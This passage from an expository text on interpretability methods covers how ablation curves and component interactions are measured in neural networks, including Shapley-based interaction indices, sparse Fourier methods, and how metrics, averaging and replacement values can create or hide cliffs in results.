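In 1986 a gradual decline in performance counted as evidence that a network spread each memory over many units, rather than using a local representation, in which each item was held by a dedicated unit and lost if that unit failed. In the recent work on arithmetic, a gradual decline counts as evidence that a network uses many narrow heuristics rather than a single shared algorithm or world model. Connectionists would have called the heuristic neurons relatively local, since a person can often describe in a sentence what one neuron does. Researchers now expect the world model to be fragile, although by the 1986 argument a world model spread over many units should also fail gradually.

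The two readings are more alike than they seem, because both depend on many small contributions that add up. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a distributed memory as "a very large set of plausible inference rules". Each connection stood for a small inference from one feature of an item to another, and the network settled on the pattern that violated the fewest inferences. They also wrote that such a network could apply many partly fitting rules at once, weighting each by its relevance. This description could, with little change, apply to the heuristic neurons found in networks that do arithmetic.

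## How is interaction between components measured?

A researcher can test whether the contributions of two components, i and j, add up by running the network four times. Let f(S) be the network's performance, such as its logit difference, when only the components in the set S survive. The interaction between i and j is

I(i, j) = f(all) − f(all without i) − f(all without j) + f(all without both).

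The formula above equals the sum of the two single losses minus the joint loss. Removing i alone lowers f by f(all) − f(all without i), removing j alone lowers it by f(all) − f(all without j), and removing both lowers it by f(all) − f(all without both). Adding the single losses and subtracting the joint loss cancels one f(all) and gives the formula.

The same four terms can also be grouped to show what the interaction means for an ablation curve:

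I(i, j) = [f(all) − f(all without j)] − [f(all without i) − f(all without both)].

The left bracket is the drop on the curve from removing j in the intact network, and the right bracket is the drop from removing j after removing i. The interaction is how much smaller j's drop is when i is removed first. A negative interaction means that removing i first makes j's drop larger.

### Three networks with two components

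Three hypothetical networks each have two components. All three score 4 when intact and 0 with both components ablated, and they differ only in their scores when one component remains.

| | Additive | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, both components present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score, one component present | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Score, neither present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 4 | 8 | 0 |
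| Joint loss | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0 | +4 | −4 |

If a network needs both components to score its 4 points, removing either one loses all 4, so adding the two single-removal losses counts the same points twice. If either component is enough on its own, removing just one loses nothing, so the sum leaves out those 4 points.

Chen and colleagues, whose ADDER, AND and OR gates correspond to these three cases, prove that a search that tests one connection at a time will miss some connections. Corrupting connections in an intact run finds every member of ADDER and AND gates but not of OR gates. Restoring connections in a corrupted run finds every member of ADDER and OR gates but not of AND gates. This is because, as the table shows, removing one component from the intact network has no effect if either suffices, and restoring one to an empty network has no effect if both are needed.

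In network B, the interaction between the writer w and any of the twenty readers is 0.5, and between two readers it is 0. If ten components share the writing equally, the interaction between each writer and each reader falls to 0.05. There are now 200 writer–reader pairs instead of 20, so the interactions still total 10. A world model spread over many components would therefore produce many interactions that are each hard to detect.

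A test that takes less compute pairs each component with the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use four runs: the original input, an uninformative input, the original input with the component's output taken from the uninformative one, and the uninformative input with the component's output taken from the original. Combining the four scores as above gives the interaction, which is how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing. They prove that this interaction is zero whenever later layers respond to the two changes additively. Otherwise its size is at most the product of three quantities: the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later layers' response.

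Papers differ on the sign of the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the loss from ablating several components together as the sum of the single losses plus a correction for every pair and larger group. Their correction for a pair is positive when the two components can replace each other, which is the opposite of the convention here.

### The Shapley value

Researchers often summarise many ablations with a single score for each component, and the usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine rebuilding the network from nothing by adding its components in a random order. The marginal contribution of component i is the rise in performance when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

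φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(T with i) − f(T) ].

The sum runs over every set T of components other than i, |T| is the number of components in T, and n is the number in the whole network. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings in which the components before i are exactly those in T.

As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, recount, the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

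- efficiency: the scores of all components add up to f(all) − f(none);
- symmetry: interchangeable components get equal scores;
- dummy: a component that never changes the performance gets zero;
- linearity: if f is the sum of two performance measures, each score is the sum of the scores under the two measures.

Each component has a Shapley value of 2 in all three networks. In the additive network, a component adds 2 whether it joins first or last. In the both-needed network, it adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins last, which averages to 2. In the either-suffices network, it adds 4 if it joins first and 0 if it joins last, which also averages to 2. The axioms allow no other result because the two components are interchangeable in each network, so they must get equal scores that add up to 4.

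The Shapley value does not reflect such differences in larger networks either. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) shows that it depends only on the odd part of f, which for any set S of components is half the difference between the score when only S survives and the score when only the other components survive. The three small networks have the same odd part, because swapping the surviving component for the other one does not change the score in any of them. They differ only in the even part, which is half the sum of those two scores.

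Neuroscientists used the Shapley value in lesion studies before interpretability researchers adopted it. Alon Keinan and co-authors introduced multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in 2004. A follow-up, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, treats the elements of a brain or cell as players in a game, where a coalition's value is the performance measured with those elements intact. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* later applied the method to every neuron and connection of an artificial network, and a machine-learning method called Neuron Shapley used Shapley values to rank neurons in image classifiers. According to *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, a study of stroke patients, multi-perturbation analysis can measure interactions between elements as well as their contributions.

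### How the interaction depends on the other components

In a network with more than two components, the interaction between i and j can depend on which others are present. For any set T of other components, the interaction in the context T is

I(i, j | T) = f(T with both) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).

If T contains every other component, this is the interaction in the intact network.

Suppose a network has three components and scores 4 if at least two of them remain, and 0 otherwise. In the intact network, removing one component leaves the score unchanged and removing two lowers it by 4, so every pair has an interaction of 0 + 0 − 4 = −4. After one component is removed, removing either or both of the others lowers the score by 4, so their interaction is 4 + 4 − 4 = +4. The same two components look redundant in the intact network but dependent on each other once the third is removed.

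Interaction indices are formulas that combine these context-dependent interactions into one score for each pair or larger group of components. They differ mainly in how they weight the contexts.

The Möbius decomposition, also called the Harsanyi decomposition after the economist John Harsanyi, takes no average. It starts from the network with everything ablated and gives each group S the term

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

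The term for a pair is its interaction in the empty context, where all other components are ablated. The score of any set of surviving components is exactly the sum of the terms for all the groups inside it. In the three-component network, each single component has a term of 0, each pair has a term of 4, and the triple has a term of −8, so the intact score is 3 × 4 − 8 = 4.

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between components over contexts. Earlier work defined it for pairs of players, which here are components, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to groups of any size and gave it an axiomatic basis. For components i and j, the index is the average interaction over random orderings of the players, where the pair counts as a single player and the context is whatever comes before it. This gives every context size equal weight. The index also equals the difference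 between i's Shapley value when j is always present and its value when j is always absent. It does not satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values of the single components already add up to the whole score and the scores for pairs come on top of that total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley–Taylor index to restore efficiency. The researcher first chooses a maximum group size. With a maximum of 2, only single components and pairs get scores. Each single component's score is its gain when added to the empty network. Each pair's score is its interaction averaged over random orders, measured in the context of the components that come before both members. These contexts tend to be smaller than they would be if the pair were treated as a single player. The scores of groups of the maximum size also include the interactions of any larger groups.

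Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. It is the solution to a regression problem in which each component gets a number and the numbers of the surviving components should add up, as nearly as possible, to the network's score. The fit has to be exact for the full and the empty network, and for the other subsets it uses the weight

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

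where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Faith-Shap keeps these weights and adds a number for every pair, or for larger groups if the researcher wants them. Its scores for pairs work out as an average over contexts that gives the most weight to those of medium size.

With only two components there is just one context, the empty one, so all these indices give 0, +4 and −4 for the pairs in the three small networks. In the three-component network they diverge:

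| Measure | Contexts | Score for each pair | Score for each single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction in the intact network | all other components present | −4 | – |
| Möbius decomposition | no other components present | +4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | all sizes equally | 0 | 1.33 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | mostly small | +1.33 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | mostly medium | 0 | 1.33 |

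A score of 0 here is the result of cancellation, and the pairs are far from independent.

Tsai and colleagues describe a task that needs at least two people, where a group of s people earns s units minus 0.1 for every pair. They argue that the score for a pair should be close to −0.1. With eleven people, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and the Shapley–Taylor index gives a positive score. The Shapley–Taylor score is positive because the index gives the most weight to the smallest groups, where the two-person requirement creates a strong positive interaction.

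Averaging an interaction over contexts is useful for predicting performance across many different subsets of components. The interaction measured in the intact network is better suited to predicting what happens when a working network loses a few components, because much of an averaged index is computed from networks that have lost most of theirs.

Even a full set of scores for pairs can miss an interaction among three components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses the parity function of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two of the inputs gives no information about the output. Some indices give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of 0.25 or −0.25.

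One proposal is to report both the synergy of each pair, which is the largest positive interaction found in any context, and its redundancy, which is the size of the largest negative one. Each pair in the three-component network would have a synergy of 4 and a redundancy of 4, but a Shapley interaction index of 0.

### Too many subsets to test

A network with n components has 2^n subsets that ablation could leave in place, or about a million for 20 components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 attention heads and MLPs, so testing every subset is impossible. Measuring the interaction of every pair in the intact network would take 557,040 joint ablations for each prompt, and a network with 300,000 neurons has about 45 billion pairs. Researchers therefore have to estimate interactions from a sample.

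Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value. The researcher adds the components one by one in a random order, records each marginal contribution and averages over many orders. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) proves that (2r²/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) orders are enough to bring all n estimates within ε of the true values with probability 1 − δ, where r is the range of the performance measure. For 1,056 components, an error of a tenth of the range and 95 per cent confidence, the worst-case figure is about 2,130 orders, or more than two million runs. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) calculates how many samples are enough when the range or variance of a component's marginal contributions is known.

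That variance shows which networks are not additive. A component contributes 2 on average in all three small networks. In the additive network it contributes 2 in every order, while in the other two it contributes 0 in half of the orders and 4 in the rest. The variance does not show whether the components depend on each other or can substitute for each other.

Permutation sampling can also estimate interactions, using four runs for each sampled context. Aghilar and colleagues use the same random replacement values in all four runs, so part of the noise cancels when they combine the scores. They prove that this makes the estimate more precise only if the scores of subsets that differ by one component vary together strongly enough.

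Another approach is to ablate many random subsets of components and fit the regression behind the Shapley value to the results. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added confidence intervals to this method and a way to detect when the estimates have converged. Testing each random subset together with its complement, the set of all components it leaves out, makes the estimates more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that this pairing keeps all two-way interactions from distorting the Shapley values, without extra computation. To measure the interactions themselves, the regression also needs a coefficient for each pair, which is more than half a million coefficients for 1,056 components.

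### Looking for the few interactions that matter

Methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid listing every pair by assuming that only a few interactions are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write performance as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group of components:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of members of G that are in S) × F(G), summed over all groups G.

The term for a group adds F(G) if an even number of its members survive and subtracts F(G) if an odd number do. In the three small networks, the pair's coefficient F is 0, +1 and −1, which is a quarter of the interaction in each case. Network B has 2^21 (about 2.1 million) possible terms, but only 42 are nonzero: a constant, one term for each of the 21 components and one for each pair of w with a reader. A sparse method would be well suited to this kind of bottleneck.

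SPEX ablates subsets chosen so that the coefficients merge into a small number of sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, changes in the sum's sign across related subsets identify the components that coefficient belongs to. The procedure uses an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel.

Kang and colleagues developed the method to find which words in a prompt a language model combines. They masked words rather than ablating components, but the mathematics is the same. The method scales to about 1,000 words. For 100 words, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five words, although there are 75 million possible groups of five. They chose Fourier terms over Möbius terms because an earlier method based on the Möbius decomposition amplified noise and failed in practice.

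In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In their tests, more than 80 per cent of the groups obtained by dropping one word from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the words and trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's output from which words were masked. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of their tasks.

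The method was also applied to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each head treated as words had been. The trees did much worse in simulations where large interactions occurred without smaller ones inside them, as in parity, whose three-way interaction contains no two-way interaction for the trees to build on.

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network the trees imitate. ProxySHAP, from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the trees and the network. The correction is noisy, and for interactions among up to k of n components, they advise using it only when n is below about 30 or when there are far more than n^(k−1) samples. For 1,056 components, that means far more than about a thousand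 samples for pairs and far more than 1.1 million for triples.

### Checking an estimate

An interaction combines four measurements, so it needs error bars more than a single loss does. If each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the interaction has a standard error of 0.1. That would hide the interactions of 0.05 between a writer and a reader when ten components share the writing. Using the same prompts for all four runs reduces the error because much of the variation between prompts cancels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts and could distinguish interactions as small as 0.004 from zero.

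When a researcher tests every pair, some will look significant by chance. With 557,040 pairs and 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 28,000 would have intervals that exclude zero even if the network were perfectly additive. The researcher has to correct for the number of tests or confirm the strongest results on new prompts.

Researchers test the scores by fitting them on one group of random ablations and using them to predict performance on held-out subsets. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of squared prediction error to total variation in performance across subsets. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random test subsets for each prompt, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000.

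The same test can show whether a network is additive. Butler and colleagues found that as they added data, the R² of a purely additive fit stopped improving while a fit with interactions kept improving, which suggests that the words' effects were not purely additive.

In the three-component network above, Faith-Shap gives every pair a score of 0, so the network looks additive. But its scores predict a performance of 1.33 with one component intact and 2.67 with two, when the true values are 0 and 4. The predictions are wrong for six of the eight subsets, and R² is only 0.67.

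Researchers also have to report which subsets they sampled. If each of 1,056 components is kept with probability 1/2, almost every sample keeps between 475 and 580 of them. A network that performs at chance with half its components missing would score close to its minimum on nearly all of these subsets, and the results would reveal little about how it works when intact. An ablation curve that stops after 20 removals always keeps at least 1,036 components, so it covers none of these subsets.

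Butler and colleagues studied attention heads by ablating only those in three neighbouring layers at a time and keeping the rest of the network intact. The interactions they measured therefore describe a mostly working network, but exclude those between heads in distant layers. A sample of contexts may also miss the one in which a component becomes redundant. Aghilar and colleagues show that an incomplete sample can then overstate, but not understate, the part of a component's contribution that no other component can supply.

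## How much of a curve's shape comes from the metric, the averaging and the ablation method?

Researchers compute ablation curves and interactions from a score, and they choose how to score the network, which runs to average and what to put in place of an ablated output. Each choice can turn a straight line into a sudden drop, or smooth a sudden drop into a gradual slope, without any change to the network.

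### How a threshold makes a cliff

Each of the twenty components in the additive network A adds 0.5 logits to the correct answer's lead. If a rival answer has a head start of 4.2 logits, perhaps from a part of the network that the researcher never ablates, the intact network favours the correct answer by 10 − 4.2 = 5.8, and k removals reduce the lead to 5.8 − 0.5k. After eleven removals the lead is 0.3 and the network still answers correctly, but the twelfth takes the lead to −0.2 and makes the answer wrong.

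| Components removed | Logit difference | Answer | Probability of correct answer | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | right | 99.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3.8 | right | 97.8% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1.8 | right | 85.8% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.3 | right | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 12 | −0.2 | wrong | 45.0% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | −2.2 | wrong | 10.0% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| 20 | −4.2 | wrong | 1.5% | 4.21 | 4.18 |

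The probabilities are calculated as if these were the only two possible answers. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability. KL divergence measures how far the ablated network's output probabilities differ from the intact network's, and it almost matches the loss here because the intact network was nearly certain of the correct answer.

Only the logit difference falls in a straight line. Probability barely changes over the first four removals, falls by 41 percentage points between the eighth and the twelfth, and then levels off. The first removal raises the loss by 0.002 and the last raises it by 0.49, although the components are identical.

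If we score this network by accuracy and remove one component at a time, none of the components seems to matter, yet removing all twenty makes the answer wrong. Redundant components produce the same pattern. Suppose we pick two separate groups of six components. Removing either group leaves the answer right, and removing both makes it wrong, so the interaction in accuracy is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, as if the groups could replace each other. Removing either group lowers the logit difference by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction in logit difference is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0. The answer stays right after either group is removed because each group contributes less than the margin, not because the other group compensates.

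The accuracy interaction between two components changes sign along the curve. With ten other components ablated, the network still answers correctly if it loses either of the two, but not if it loses both, so the interaction is −1. With eleven others ablated, losing either one makes the answer wrong, so the interaction is +1. At every other point the interaction is 0.

Loss has a more consistent bias than probability. Log probability rises more slowly as the correct answer's lead grows, so two components that each add a fixed amount to that lead always have a negative interaction on this scale. Ablating either of the two groups of six raises the loss by 0.056, while ablating both raises it by 0.795. On the probability scale, interactions are negative while the correct answer is ahead and positive when it is behind.

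### Metrics in published experiments

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend logit difference for the same reason that network A's line is straight: components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component can therefore easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, but not the probability by a fixed number of percentage points. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They warn that with right-or-wrong scoring, an important component may look useless because removing it doesn't change the answer, while one of many contributing components may look decisive because removing it does. In the example above, removing the twelfth component changes the answer only because eleven others had already been removed.

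Logit difference has weaknesses too. If the rival answer's logit is higher than the correct one's, damage that pushes the network towards guessing can raise the difference and look like an improvement. The metric also ignores all other answers. If an ablated network answered "226 − 68 =" with 172, the logit difference between 158 and 168 might not reveal the mistake. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it would register the change, but also many changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They consider accuracy good for confirming a finished hypothesis, since a correct answer is often what ultimately matters.

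Some of the evidence for this advice comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Activation patching here works like ablation in reverse. The researcher corrupts a prompt, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", runs the network on it, and restores one component's output from the original run to see how much of the original answer returns. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens of the subject in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The probability plot therefore suggests that the network recalls facts mainly at one position, while the logit-difference plot shows a much more even spread.

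Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda studied indirect object identification, a standard task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Two attention heads are known to lower the correct name's logit. After corruption the correct name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out. Both heads were visible in the logit difference, which has no such floor. *Answer, Assemble, Ace (2024)*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities partly for this reason.

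Zhang and Nanda also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once and compared the peak effect with the sum of the layers' separate effects. The joint effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger. With probability as the metric and random noise as the corruption, it was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. Probability would give some excess even in an additive network, because it rises at an increasing rate from a low starting point. The excess usually appeared with logit difference too, so the metric is unlikely to explain all of it. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may perform one computation together, or that restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing between its layers.

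### Interactions that vanish on another scale

Psychologists faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds. The probability of a correct response falls over time in both conditions but falls further in one, so condition and delay interact. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because probability is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link quality to probability. Under two of them, quality also fell further in that condition. Under another it fell equally in both, and under the last it fell further in the other condition.

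An absence of interaction can also depend on the metric when both components have an effect. Suppose the correct answer's probability is 0.9 in the intact network, 0.8 without component i, 0.7 without j and 0.6 without both. The losses in probability are exactly additive. If there is only one rival answer, the corresponding logit differences are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The single losses are then 0.81 and 1.35, the joint loss is 1.79 and the interaction is +0.37.

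Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Loftus calls them crossover interactions, and later psychologists, including Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), call them nonremovable. They include cases where a factor has an effect in one condition and none in the other. The gate in network B produces such a case, because removing a reader lowers the logit difference by 0.5 while the writer w is in place but has no effect once w is removed. A rescaling that keeps equal scores equal and unequal scores unequal cannot make those two effects the same, so it cannot make network B additive.

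This is a more reliable sign of a bottleneck than the size of an interaction, but only if the metric does not create the ties itself. Accuracy gives the same score to a lead of 5.8 and a lead of 0.3, which is why it produced crossover interactions in an additive network. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hide real differences in much the same way. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a paper on interactions in psychology, lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale.

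Loftus notes that the problem disappears when the exact link between the measured and the underlying quantity is known, because the researcher can then convert the data and analyse the underlying quantity. Psychologists rarely know this link, but for a transformer it is a fixed formula, and the logits are available without any conversion. This is a good argument for using logit difference when the components write directly to the answer, though normalisation, which also causes some self-repair, makes the relationship slightly nonlinear. For a component in an early layer that acts through many later ones, there is no general reason to expect additive effects on any scale.

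### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about how abilities change as networks grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In published plots, accuracy stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the metric creates the steep rise. If a network gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. If p improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3 to 59 per cent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

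"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, so part of the apparent jump came from tests too small to detect low accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when a score based on the predicted probabilities replaced a right-or-wrong score.

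Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists objected that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey, rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" and describes the cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench as notably strict. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* still treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

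The same arithmetic applies to ablation, with the number of components removed in place of model size. If an ablation lowers the probability of each digit in a five-token answer from 0.99 to 0.8, accuracy falls from 95 to 33 per cent. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism fails all at once. If the logit difference falls just as abruptly, the scoring rule cannot explain the drop.

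### Averaging over prompts

Averaging can do the opposite and turn cliffs into a straight line. Suppose we test the twenty-component network on many prompts, with the rival's head start spread evenly between 0 and 10 logits. Accuracy on each prompt drops from 1 to 0 at the removal where its margin runs out. After k removals, the network is still right on the prompts whose margin exceeds 0.5k, which make up a fraction 1 − k/20 of the total. Average accuracy therefore falls linearly with k.

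For an additive network, the accuracy curve over a test set shows how the margins are spread. If all the prompts are about equally hard, the network starts getting them wrong at about the same point, and average accuracy drops sharply there. Keng and Sun's accuracy curve for medical definitions reached chance after 20 removals, which could mean that the network depends on a few specialised components or that its margins were small on most of the questions. Plotting the logit difference for each prompt separately would help distinguish these explanations.

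An average can also depend on the order of the calculation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines faithfulness, the percentage of the full network's logit difference that remains when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, a set of components and connections thought to perform a task. For the best-known circuit, proposed for indirect object identification, the original researchers averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues took the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher scores.

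Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 3.4/4.1, or 83 per cent, while averaging the separate percentages, 75 and 400, gives 237.5 per cent. In the real data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

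### Averaging over removal orders

Removing components at random adds a second kind of averaging. Suppose each component survives independently with probability q. Network A then keeps a share q of its output on average. In network B, a reader contributes only if both it and w survive, so the average share is q².

Both averages are smooth curves. At q = 0.8, network B keeps 64 per cent on average, but hardly any run is near that figure. In one run out of five, w is missing and the network keeps nothing, and in the others it keeps about 80 per cent. At q = 0.5, the average is 25 per cent, but half the runs keep nothing and the other half keep about 50 per cent.

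A q² curve also does not prove that there is a shared bottleneck. If each of the twenty readers has its own private writer, a reader contributes only if both it and its writer survive, so the average is q², the same as with a shared bottleneck. But single runs now cluster around q², because losing one writer silences only one reader.

It is therefore better to plot the runs individually, or to show the distribution of logit differences at a few fixed numbers of removals. The largest drop from a single removal in each run is also useful. With a starting logit difference of 10, this drop is always 0.5 in network A and averages about 5 in network B. Noise inflates any maximum, so the drop needs checking on repeated measurements.

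Which component causes the drop is also informative. In network B it is almost always w, whatever the order. When a threshold in the metric causes the cliff, as in the example with the head start, the drop comes from whichever component is ablated twelfth, and that component changes from run to run.

### What the replacement value does

The curve can depend on what replaces an ablated component's output. In network A with no head start, replacing the output with zeros only removes the component's support for the correct answer. Under resample ablation, the replacement is the component's output for another prompt, which adds 0.5 to that prompt's answer. If every ablated component takes its output from the same other prompt, all this support goes to one wrong answer, and the correct answer's lead over it is 10 − k after k removals. This line is twice as steep as with zeros, and the answer becomes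 wrong at the eleventh removal. If each component takes its output from a different prompt with a different answer, the support is spread across wrong answers, and the correct answer stays ahead through the eighteenth removal.

The replacement can also put later layers into states that never occurred in training, so they fail for reasons unrelated to the lost information. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to a name's input vector. In the intact model, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, the two names received weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the names instead kept the heads' normal attention pattern but reversed the names' roles. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda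 concluded that the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information, and they raise the same concern about ablation.

Li and Janson try to separate the harm of removing a component's information about the input from the harm of spoofing, which is inserting misleading information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with one constant vector, which carries no information about the current input. They choose the constant by gradient descent to minimize the task loss. Any other method that picks a replacement without regard to the input amounts to drawing constants at random, so its average loss cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any loss above this minimum must come from spoofing.

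For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, about eight-ninths of the loss from zero-ablating a typical component comes from using zero instead of the optimal constant. When Li and Janson kept the best circuit of 1,000 connections they could find and ablated the rest, the loss was 62 per cent lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88 per cent lower than with resampled outputs.

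In optimal ablation, the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so the researcher has to refit the constants at each point on the curve. The constants also depend on the test set. If most prompts had the same answer, a constant that promoted that answer would lower the loss without any information about the prompt, and the curve would look better than it should.

Mean and resample ablation preserve any part of a component's output that is the same for all the prompts, so they miss its effect. Suppose w in network B writes "this is a subtraction" and every test prompt is a subtraction. Mean ablation of w leaves that signal intact, so the gate stays open and the curve never shows a cliff. Zero ablation removes the signal, and performance collapses. The researcher decides whether identifying the operation counts as part of the task.

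Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program, so its true mechanism is known. The program calculates what share of the preceding characters are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection is left out. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with resample ablation but checked the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. Their three search algorithms therefore appeared to make mistakes, but all three performed perfectly when checked against the circuit that resample ablation requires.

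The score of the best-known circuit also depends on the method. It was originally 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference, under mean ablation at chosen word positions. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole components. Some reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below 0. They also compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different procedure.

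Performance need not rise steadily as a network's components are restored, because a partial circuit can score above 100 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models (2024)* found a circuit for one kind of ambiguous sentence with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full network's. The score approached 1 as more features were included, but not steadily. A circuit can outperform the whole network if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer, so removing those components makes an ablation curve rise.

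### Ablation methods in recent work

Some results still depend on the choice of replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)*, circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input from which they had been extracted. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. When 71 to 95 per cent of the connections were ablated, models with at least 410 million parameters had accuracy below 0.4 per cent under zero ablation, but between 14 and 68 per cent under mean ablation.

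*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* tested its circuits with mean ablation. In early results, the circuits did much worse on a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant part could be set to any value it had taken on the original training data.

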